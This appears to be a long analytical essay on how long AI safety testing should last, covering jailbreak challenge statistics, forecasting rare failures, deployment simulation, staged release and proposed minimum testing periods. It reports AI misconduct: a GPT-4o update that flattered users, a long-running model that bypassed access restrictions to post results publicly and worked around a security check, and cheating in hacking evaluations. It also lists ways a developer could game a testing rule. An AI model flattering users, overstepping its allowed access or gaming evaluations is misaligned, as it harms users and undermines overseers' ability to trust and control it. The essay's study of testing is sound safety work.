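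The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic built a more practical version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons.

| | Bounty program | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 months | 7 days |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Tester-hours | over 3,000 | about 3,700 |
| Hours per participant | about 16 | about 11 |
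| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

The challenge figures cover only people who got past at least one question. In total, 13,960 users tried the challenge, spending more than 10,000 hours on it.

The one-week challenge therefore involved more work in total than the two-month bounty, and about ten times as much per day. Finding one universal jailbreak in the challenge doesn't show that the second system was weaker, because if testers find one per 3,700 hours on average, 3,000 hours of testing will find none about 44% of the time.

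### Three days or seven

In the public challenge, no participant got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The other two did not meet its criteria.

If participants worked at a steady rate, a three-day test would have ended after about 1,600 hours and a five-day test after 2,600, both without a complete failure. In either case, Anthropic would have concluded that the filters had resisted everyone. After seven days, it knew that people could beat the filters and had four working examples to learn from.

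By the rule of three, the three-day result of 1,600 hours without a complete failure is compatible with failures as often as about once every 530 hours. The rate over the whole week was one every 925 hours. The three-day result would have been accurate, but too weak to predict what happened three days later.

The four successes also came unusually late. If they had been equally likely to come at any point in the week, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been less than 1%. Participants may have needed several days to learn how the filters behaved. In that case, a larger team working the same total hours in a shorter window would find less. Alternatively, the $10,000 and $20,000 prizes that Anthropic announced on the third day may have attracted more effort. The published hours are not broken down by day, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

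The challenge was easier than a real attack because participants got automated feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. In normal use, Anthropic could update them after spotting an attack. A real attacker might therefore need more hours, but would not have to stop after a week.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compares how long AISI's experts took to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes for the first model, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. By publication, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

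Each time comes from a single search on one model, so luck could explain part of the 40-fold gap. If the two models were equally hard to break, with the same chance of success in every hour, a gap that large would still occur about one time in 20. Testers also needed a new method, which makes a real improvement more likely.

Other safeguards were much weaker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) says breaking them took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defenses. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

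Stronger safeguards make a fixed testing window less informative. The table below assumes that experts are equally likely to succeed in every hour. The 280-hour row shows what would happen if the time they need rose another 40-fold.

| Average time to find a universal jailbreak | Chance of finding one in 8 expert hours | In 40 hours | In 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
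| 7 hours | 68% | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| 280 hours | 3% | 13% | 44% |
| 2,800 hours | 0.3% | 1% | 6% |

One expert working for a week can easily tell a 10-minute safeguard from a much stronger one. But that expert has an 87% chance of finding nothing in a 280-hour safeguard and a 99% chance of finding nothing in one ten times stronger, so finding nothing barely helps distinguish the two. If a company keeps its tests at one week while its safeguards improve, more of those tests will find nothing, even though people with more time can still break the safeguards. If experts also need time to learn how a safeguard behaves, short tests will do even worse than the table suggests.

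### The 2026 results

Newer results do not show a steady rise in the time needed to find universal jailbreaks. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports in a blog post that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that testers had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The times for hacking aren't directly comparable with the seven hours for biology because the tasks differ.

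The research group FAR.AI measured the cost of an attack rather than the time it took. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its July tests of four leading models, which covered chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and it found no universal jailbreak for either model for less than an estimated $14,000.

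GPT-5.6 thus failed in every round of AISI's tests but withstood all of the other organization's. The two results are compatible, since OpenAI had fixed the failures AISI reported, and AISI's experts may have been more skilled or spent more effort. But readers who saw only one result would get very different impressions of the model depending on which one they saw.

Testers also need to agree on what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. For the 2025 challenge, Anthropic had published its criteria in advance, and without them people could have counted from one to four failures.

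### Forecasting rare behavior

Testers can forecast some rare failures by extrapolating from near misses in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, mostly by researchers at Anthropic, explains one such method, which starts from the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer. Testers can measure this probability by sending the same query many times, or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.

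The researchers found a pattern in the riskiest queries. If p(n) is the probability of a harmful answer to the worst query in a typical set of n, then approximately

log(−log p(n)) = c − d log n

where c and d are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest test queries. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of p by the same proportion.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability p has risen from −4 to −3, a quarter of the way to zero. If each further tenfold increase in queries also moves it a quarter of the remaining way, it reaches about −1.7 at 100,000 queries, and the worst of those would produce a harmful answer about once in 50 tries.

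The researchers tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

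The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic test, sampling full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

A developer with only a few days could use this method to forecast a model's behavior over many more queries than it has time to run. But the forecasts rely on real users asking the same kinds of questions as the testers, and attackers change their approach when one fails. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, while going from 1,000 test queries to the billions that popular models receive each day would require a factor of more than a million. The method also works only for behaviors that someone has already thought to measure.

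A related problem is producing realistic examples of a rare behavior for people to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to generate them. None of the earlier training methods beat the simple baseline of running the original model until it produces enough real examples, then training it further on those. The slow step of collecting real examples therefore remains. If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 answers, collecting ten examples takes about a million answers.

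### More tokens and better tools

A model's test results also depend on how many tokens it is allowed to use. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports that about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model could complete a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

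AISI also estimated the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter version of METR's time horizon. For the leading models, it rose from roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator who used only the smaller budget would have reported a task length about a seventh as long.

The gains are greatest where a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on multi-step hacking. Each tenfold increase in computing added about the same amount to a model's performance, and the researchers saw no plateau.

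In late 2025, METR found only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI finds that newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so a token budget that was enough for one model may be too small for the next.

To get every result, a testing window must be at least as long as the longest attempt. Testers can run separate attempts at the same time, but the steps within each attempt have to happen in order, so renting more computers won't shorten a two-day attempt to one day.

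Staff time matters too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that two weeks of concentrated work on one model's tools and instructions raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The new setup also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimized one to reach a 25% success rate. This is one of the few direct measurements of what two weeks of skilled work can add to a test. Evaluators can presumably reuse much of that work on later models, so another two weeks each time may add less.

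### What automated testing speeds up

OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That would take one chip about 80 years, but 10,000 chips could do it in three days. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Even so, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch. It is unclear how much of the automated search OpenAI had completed by then, so this is not a direct comparison of human and automated testing. Developers still use both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) credits human testers, along with AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI, for testing versions of the successor to Anthropic's 2025 filters.

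Automation is especially useful for checking whether old failures have returned. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks.

Testers can also skip trials that would add little information. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating a test once the score is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials without affecting the scores. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single rare success may be what testers are looking for. The largest savings are therefore unlikely in tests for rare dangerous abilities.

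*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* finds a similar limit. Twenty runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next, while the full evaluation required 535 runs with budgets of 50 million tokens each. But it was hard to predict from limited data which tasks a new model could solve for the first time, and those are often the tasks safety testers most need to know about.

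People still have to check that the automated results are valid. In Anthropic's public challenge, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Staff had to find these errors and regrade the work of two participants who had nearly finished. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and in October it released a tool that helps people check an AI agent's work against the full record.

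This checking takes time even when there are few results. The public challenge closed on February 10, 2025, and Anthropic published its verdict on the four successful participants three days later.

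## Failures that appeared in use after models had passed their tests

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two models that passed their tests and then misbehaved with real users. One was an updated version of GPT-4o, and the other was a model built for long tasks. The accounts describe which tests the company ran and what those tests missed, so readers can judge whether more days of the same testing would have helped.

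### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear to the company by April 27. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and began restoring the old version on April 28, which took about a day.

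The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward signal in training, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
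|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Math, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by internal experts | How the model feels to talk to | "Slightly off", according to some |
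| Test for flattery | | Did not exist |

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the launch process. The experts who felt uneasy did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores against the experts' vague unease. It launched the update because the trial users liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

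A longer user trial would probably have strengthened the case for launching. Suppose 53% of users preferred the new version in side-by-side comparisons. After 1,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 56%, so the preference might not be real. After 10,000, it runs from 52% to 54%, and the new version looks clearly better. The extra data would have measured how much people enjoyed the replies more precisely, but the question was whether the replies were good for them.

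More time could have helped the experts work out what was bothering them and write a test for it. But OpenAI already had the suspicion and the background research, and a basic test for flattery need not take months to write. It lacked a rule that let a concern about the model's personality stop a launch. Afterwards OpenAI promised such a rule, added flattery tests to its launch process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

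### A model that kept trying

The model whose failures OpenAI described in July 2026 was harder to test. It could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve on a public benchmark for training a small language model and to post its results only on Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to post on GitHub, after spending an hour getting past restrictions meant to block outside access. In another case, it worked around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions. Each of its steps could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that judged one action at a time could miss their combined effect.

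OpenAI's existing tests were for models that work on shorter tasks. If a test stops every attempt after 30 minutes, even 1,000 attempts cannot include an hour-long search for a weakness. Running such tests for more days would have added attempts without making any of them longer. The conditions of the test mattered more than the amount of testing, as with weapons that fail only when ordinary troops use them.

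A longer window would still have helped if testers had used it to run longer attempts. annawang (2026) points out in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that problems involving long tasks, memory or groups of agents are harder to find in a short period. If a model can work for a week without stopping, a seven-day window leaves no time to study the result.

After pausing access, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, because it had found that its models often forgot them in long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged the rest to be minor. It gave no figures for either result.

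A developer can train a model to pass a test built from a known failure without removing the cause, so passing is weaker evidence than it looks. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford made this point about a later OpenAI model in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, and asked for evidence that improvements hold beyond the tests where a problem was seen. OpenAI offers some evidence of this for the long-running model. It reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behavior in use, and that it saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after restoring access. It does not say how much staff used the model in those weeks, so readers can't use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

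By contrast, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the model Barez was discussing, before release. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. By September 2026, OpenAI knew to look for persistence combined with unauthorized behavior.

### Risks that start before release

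The long-running model's failures appeared while only OpenAI's staff could use the model. Testing just before public release would have started too late to prevent them.

METR had warned in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Car makers crash-test a car before they sell it because the danger is mostly to its users. But before an AI model is released, someone could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research. METR still thinks pre-release testing is probably necessary, since it can prevent harm by malicious users, but wants companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

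Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies the argument to the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened long before there was a final checkpoint to test. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's controls as on the model, including whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning. An outsider could test a final checkpoint for three months and learn nothing about the monitoring or the staff's response. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is moving into the work it recommends, embedding evaluators inside AI companies, but its point about timing is sound.

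The start date of testing can therefore matter more than its length. Suppose staff begin using a model on day 0 and outside testers get it on day 60. Extending the testers' window from 7 days to 60 moves the release from day 67 to day 120, but staff still use the model untested for the first 60 days. A seven-day test before day 0 would at least give some warning. The longer window would also leave the model solely with the company for almost eight more weeks.

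Early testing also has a weakness, because the model keeps changing. METR had 15 days with early checkpoints of o3, so its tests could not show what OpenAI's later training added. AISI suggests testing at intervals instead, for example when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks, and again after release when the developer updates it significantly or connects it to new tools. The GPT-4o update would have been an obvious time for such a test.

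Testing also carries risks. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, and ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions about their own systems.

### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI, exposes a model to some of the conditions of real use before release. The researchers take a random sample of recent, de-identified conversations with the current model, cut each one off just after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and AI graders count the familiar kinds. After release, the same graders check real conversations to show how well the simulation predicted the model's behavior. Because the replays can run in parallel,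 a developer can test more conversations without lengthening the testing period.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

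OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of misbehavior rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. For 13 kinds of forbidden content, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7. With so few cases, the method's long-run accuracy could be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%.

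The table shows how often the simulation gave the closer estimate of GPT-5.4's actual rates.

| Compared with | All categories | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usual difficult prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 |
| Assuming no change since the last model | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 |

Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. That assumption is hard to beat when most rates barely change, and Williams and colleagues note that the simulation did better where they did change. Those cases matter most for a release decision, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change, so the right-hand column somewhat overstates how useful the method would be in practice.

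Part of the error should be fixable. If the replay environment had matched the live one perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. The replays were already realistic enough that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

In these experiments, the method could not be expected to measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, behavior just below that limit would occur about 5,000 times a day. The method also checks one reply at a time, so it would miss a user's dependence on the chatbot that builds up over weeks. The graders partly rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, which won't work if a future model's reasoning hides its intentions. The old conversations contain only requests made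 to an older model, so they provide little information about a new ability that nobody has used yet.

Given these limits, the method would probably have helped much with only one of OpenAI's two failures. The flattery in GPT-4o was common and probably visible in single replies, so a replay should have produced plenty of examples, though someone would still have had to tell the graders that flattery was a fault. Replayed chats would have been nearly useless for the long-running model, because its worst behavior appeared in long tasks with real tools.

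OpenAI has extended the method to AI agents, using about 120,000 coding sessions in which its own staff used GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 redid the last part of each session while another AI model imitated the responses of the files, websites and other tools, so GPT-5.5 could not damage anything real. A third model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. At first the simulations fooled it 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past tool responses. A company can run such a simulation before it gives staff the new model, which partly answers METR's objection. But the simulation starts from tasks that people gave an older model, so it would not cover work that only the new model can do.

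Outside evaluators don't have a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested how well public ones would work instead. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and 64% of the time the replays correctly identified which of two models would behave better. This evidence is much weaker, but an evaluator with only a week could collect it.

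### Staged release

Simulation can't fully replace real users, so developers also release models in stages. They give a small group access first, watch what happens, and expand access only if nothing serious goes wrong. OpenAI credits this approach with catching the long-running model's failures before more people had access. Mozilla's test channels work similarly.

A staged release, which starts with fewer users, can take longer to reveal a flaw but harm fewer people. Suppose a flaw harms one user in a million each day, and the developer needs ten cases to recognize it and three more days to withdraw the model. With a million users, the first ten cases take about ten days to appear, and about 13 people are harmed in total. With 100 million users, they appear within two and a half hours, but about 310 people are harmed, roughly 24 times as many.

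Releasing a model in stages helps only if the developer looks for the right signs before moving to the next stage. OpenAI misread one such stage, the small user trial of its GPT-4o update. The company then went from that trial to all users in two days, and recognized the problem only after the rollout was complete.

A government can also ask for a staged release. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually, with access approved customer by customer. This approach limits who can misuse a model, but it is less effective at revealing ordinary failures because a few carefully chosen customers may not use the model as the public would.

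The main objection to staged release is that some harms can't be undone. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within a day, but it couldn't reverse what people had done on the flawed version's advice. When OpenAI's long-running model posted results on GitHub, the company quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen it, and at least six later record-setting entries cite it. The leaked information was a harmless improvement to a benchmark, but nobody could recall instructions for a biological weapon either, and a single user would be enough to spread them. METR similarly distinguishes misuse by outside customers, which a company can end by taking a model offline, from misuse of a stolen copy, which it can't end that way.

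Small release stages, like small tests, are also unlikely to reveal rare disasters, so a developer that sees none may expand access more confidently than the evidence supports. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that interacting agents can behave differently depending on the size of their group, so a stage with ten agents may not predict what a thousand will do.

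People also disagree about which stage should come first. Companies usually start with their own staff, who are few, easy to monitor and unlikely to attack anyone. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarizes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's opposing argument that using a powerful model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it to the public, so a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it shouldn't use it for AI research either. This is convincing for hidden flaws that a model could pass on to later models, but less so for misuse, because public release gives criminals access they would otherwise have to steal. A company could avoid the dilemma by letting staff try the model on ordinary work first and keeping it away from AI research until it has a longer record.

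Staged release therefore works best for failures that are common enough to show up in a small group and mild enough to repair, as the flattery was. When one user could cause permanent harm, testers need to look for the problem before the first stage, and cutting the testing window from months to days is hardest to justify for these failures.

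## Minimum testing periods as rules, and how they can be gamed

A company racing its competitors has little reason to give testers an extra month to look for rare flaws. A minimum evaluation period would take that decision away from the company, as similar rules do for drugs and vaccines. By December 2026, regulators, researchers and one leading AI company had proposed waiting periods for AI that ranged from ten days to nine months. The proposals differ in when the waiting period starts and what it delays, and several are meant to slow AI development rather than to find flaws.

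### The rules and proposals

The best-known minimum testing period comes from the EU's Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025), which covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models and the systemic risks those models create, such as large-scale threats to public health or security. miclchen quotes an appendix that calls at least 20 business days, or four weeks, "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". That sentence allows shorter tests for some risks and does not define when the period begins.

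Companies that sign the Code must also submit a safety report before release, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They therefore have to finish the report before releasing a model, but they don't have to wait 20 days. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same number more cautiously. In the wording miclchen quotes, 20 business days are "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems", so a modest update might need less. AEF-1 is not legally binding.

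The American number is a maximum. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Under that wording, a company could apparently comply by giving one day of access. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government can evidently hold a model back without the framework. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1.

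On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a waiting period for the company's own models. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Safety and security work is exempt, and Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Under these terms, staff can still use the model for other work, such as writing code for Anthropic's products.

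Amodei wants a longer version of the same rule written into law for models with "significantly greater capabilities". The testing period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. He wants the rule to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement.

Two other proposals go further. annawang would bar a company from using a new model internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after registering it with an auditor. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that only models trained at least nine months earlier should be allowed to assist AI research.

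| Rule or proposal | Length | What starts the clock | What has to wait | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | at least 20 business days for most tests | no event named | release waits for a report, not for the 20 days | voluntary way to comply with EU law |
| AEF-1 | often at least 20 business days for novel systems | no event named | nothing | voluntary standard |
| US framework | up to 30 days | the government getting access | nothing formally | voluntary |
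| Anthropic's hold | 14 days | end of training | using the model to improve future models | company experiment |
| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 days at first | presumably the end of training | the same, for much stronger models | proposed law |
| annawang's proposal | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | registration with an auditor | all internal use except safety testing | proposed law |
| Lifland and colleagues' proposal | about 9 months | end of training | use in AI research | proposed law |

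A hold can also end when a company meets a condition instead of on a set date. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Parekh, the pause will last until the company improves the classifiers that detect misuse. A condition fits the purpose of a hold better than a fixed number of days, but Anthropic itself decides when it has met this condition.

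### Finding flaws or slowing development

The EU Code, AEF-1 and the US framework aim to find flaws before release, while Anthropic's hold, Amodei's proposal and the nine-month rule mainly concern the pace of development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. annawang's rule would serve both purposes to some extent, because a company may use the model only for safety testing while it waits.

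The published estimates of these holds' effects cover only how much they would slow AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates how long each hold would delay superintelligence. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) does the same for two earlier milestones.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day hold | Delay from a longer hold |
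|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The delays can exceed a single hold because each new generation of models has to wait. They are still small because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström's simpler calculation for the 14-day hold assumed six generations and no progress during each wait, which gave a delay of 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37.

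Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about a third of a year, while Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. Their estimates broadly agree with Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because both sets come from models built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Lifland belongs to. Lifland also warns that his figures are the middle of very wide ranges and that he generously assumed the hold applies to every small improvement.

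A hold's effect can depend more on which work it blocks than on how long it lasts. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Lifland estimates that this one-time, six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days while other research continues. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think that capping the share of computing power a company spends on improving its models would slow development about as well as a waiting period, or slightly better, and would take effect sooner.

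None of these figures is evidence about testing. During a 60-day hold, a company could test the model thoroughly or leave it unused on a server. The forecast delay to superintelligence would be the same either way, but testers could find flaws only in the first case. Conversely, a month of testing could reveal a serious flaw without slowing development if the company's researchers used the same model to build its successor in the meantime.

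### The case for a fixed minimum

A legal minimum would protect testing time when executives have already chosen a launch date, as they had for GPT-4o. Testers would not have to argue for a third week if the minimum covered it, but they would still have to argue for any time beyond the minimum, as they do now.

A law would also bind competitors equally. Suppose one company plans to release a model on June 1 and its rival on June 15. If both add four weeks of testing, the dates become June 29 and July 13, and the first company keeps its two-week lead. If only the first company adds four weeks, it releases two weeks after its rival. Häggström criticizes Amodei for adopting only 14 days without a guarantee that others will follow, and argues that a company on course for catastrophe should take any delay it can get. Amodei's choice shows how much competition limits voluntary rules, since he is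 willing to wait 14 days alone but wants the law to require at least 60.

The strongest practical argument for a minimum testing period is that dates are easy to check. An auditor needs two dates and proof that the model did not change between them. Lifland and colleagues think the ideal system would instead cap the total risk a company may impose, with independent assessors to enforce the cap. They concede that this system would take longer to prepare and would depend on subjective judgments, which would make it vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

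Even so, some judgment is hard to avoid. Amodei's rule applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company that wants to skip the wait can dispute what counts as significant.

### One model under a 20-day rule

Suppose a law requires that outside testers have access to a model for at least 20 business days before its public release. A company is about to finish a model called Larch and wants to comply without delaying its launch or finding inconvenient problems. It could do this in at least six ways, and the table lists the closest real case for each. None of these cases shows a developer evading a rule, but they show that the conditions already occur for ordinary reasons.

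| What the company does | Closest documented case | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives testers an early checkpoint | METR's 15 days with o3 were on early checkpoints | Register a fingerprint of the weights |
| Gives access but too few staff or queries | Unknown, because developers rarely publish tester-hours | Count tester-hours and trials |
| Calls the model a minor update | The flattering GPT-4o update reached all users within two days | Compare it with the last model that waited |
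| Changes the model after testing | OpenAI changed the system prompts of models already in use | Restart the clock |
| Uses the model internally meanwhile | Staff used Claude Mythos for four months while the public waited | Start the clock before internal use |
| Releases it whatever the results | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without the experiments Apollo wanted | Report the time spent on results; allow someone to block release |

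**An early checkpoint.** The company gives testers a version of Larch that still has four weeks of training to go. Training and testing finish on the same day, and the launch goes ahead on schedule. The testers get their 20 days but never test the model that the public will use. Google's tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro had a similar limit because the outside groups had a checkpoint from February 2024, according to miclchen.

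annawang's remedy is for the company to file a hash of the weights with an auditor. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the weights produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, so the company gives away no secrets. On launch day the auditor checks that the released weights have the same hash as the tested ones.

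The match is almost too strict, because if the company compresses the weights to make Larch cheaper to run, the hash changes even if the model behaves almost identically. annawang therefore lists another option, starting the clock at any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the final one, but then somebody has to judge similarity. The hash also leaves out everything outside the weights, such as the system prompt, content filters and tools the model can use. The EU Code treats versions with different tools or safeguards as potentially different versions of the same model, so an auditor could require a hash of those files as well.

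Early access is still useful, because testers can prepare and may catch a problem while it is easy to fix. A rule can allow early access but count only the days testers spend with the registered version.

**Access with few staff or queries.** Suppose the testers get the final version, but the company limits them to 500 requests a day and the evaluator can spare only two people for half of each day. Over 20 days, they can make 10,000 requests and work 160 hours. If none of the requests produces a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 3,300. If experts need an average of 280 hours to find a universal jailbreak, the two testers have a 44% chance of finding one. Ten people working full-time for the same 20 days would put in 1,600 hours and almost certainly find one.

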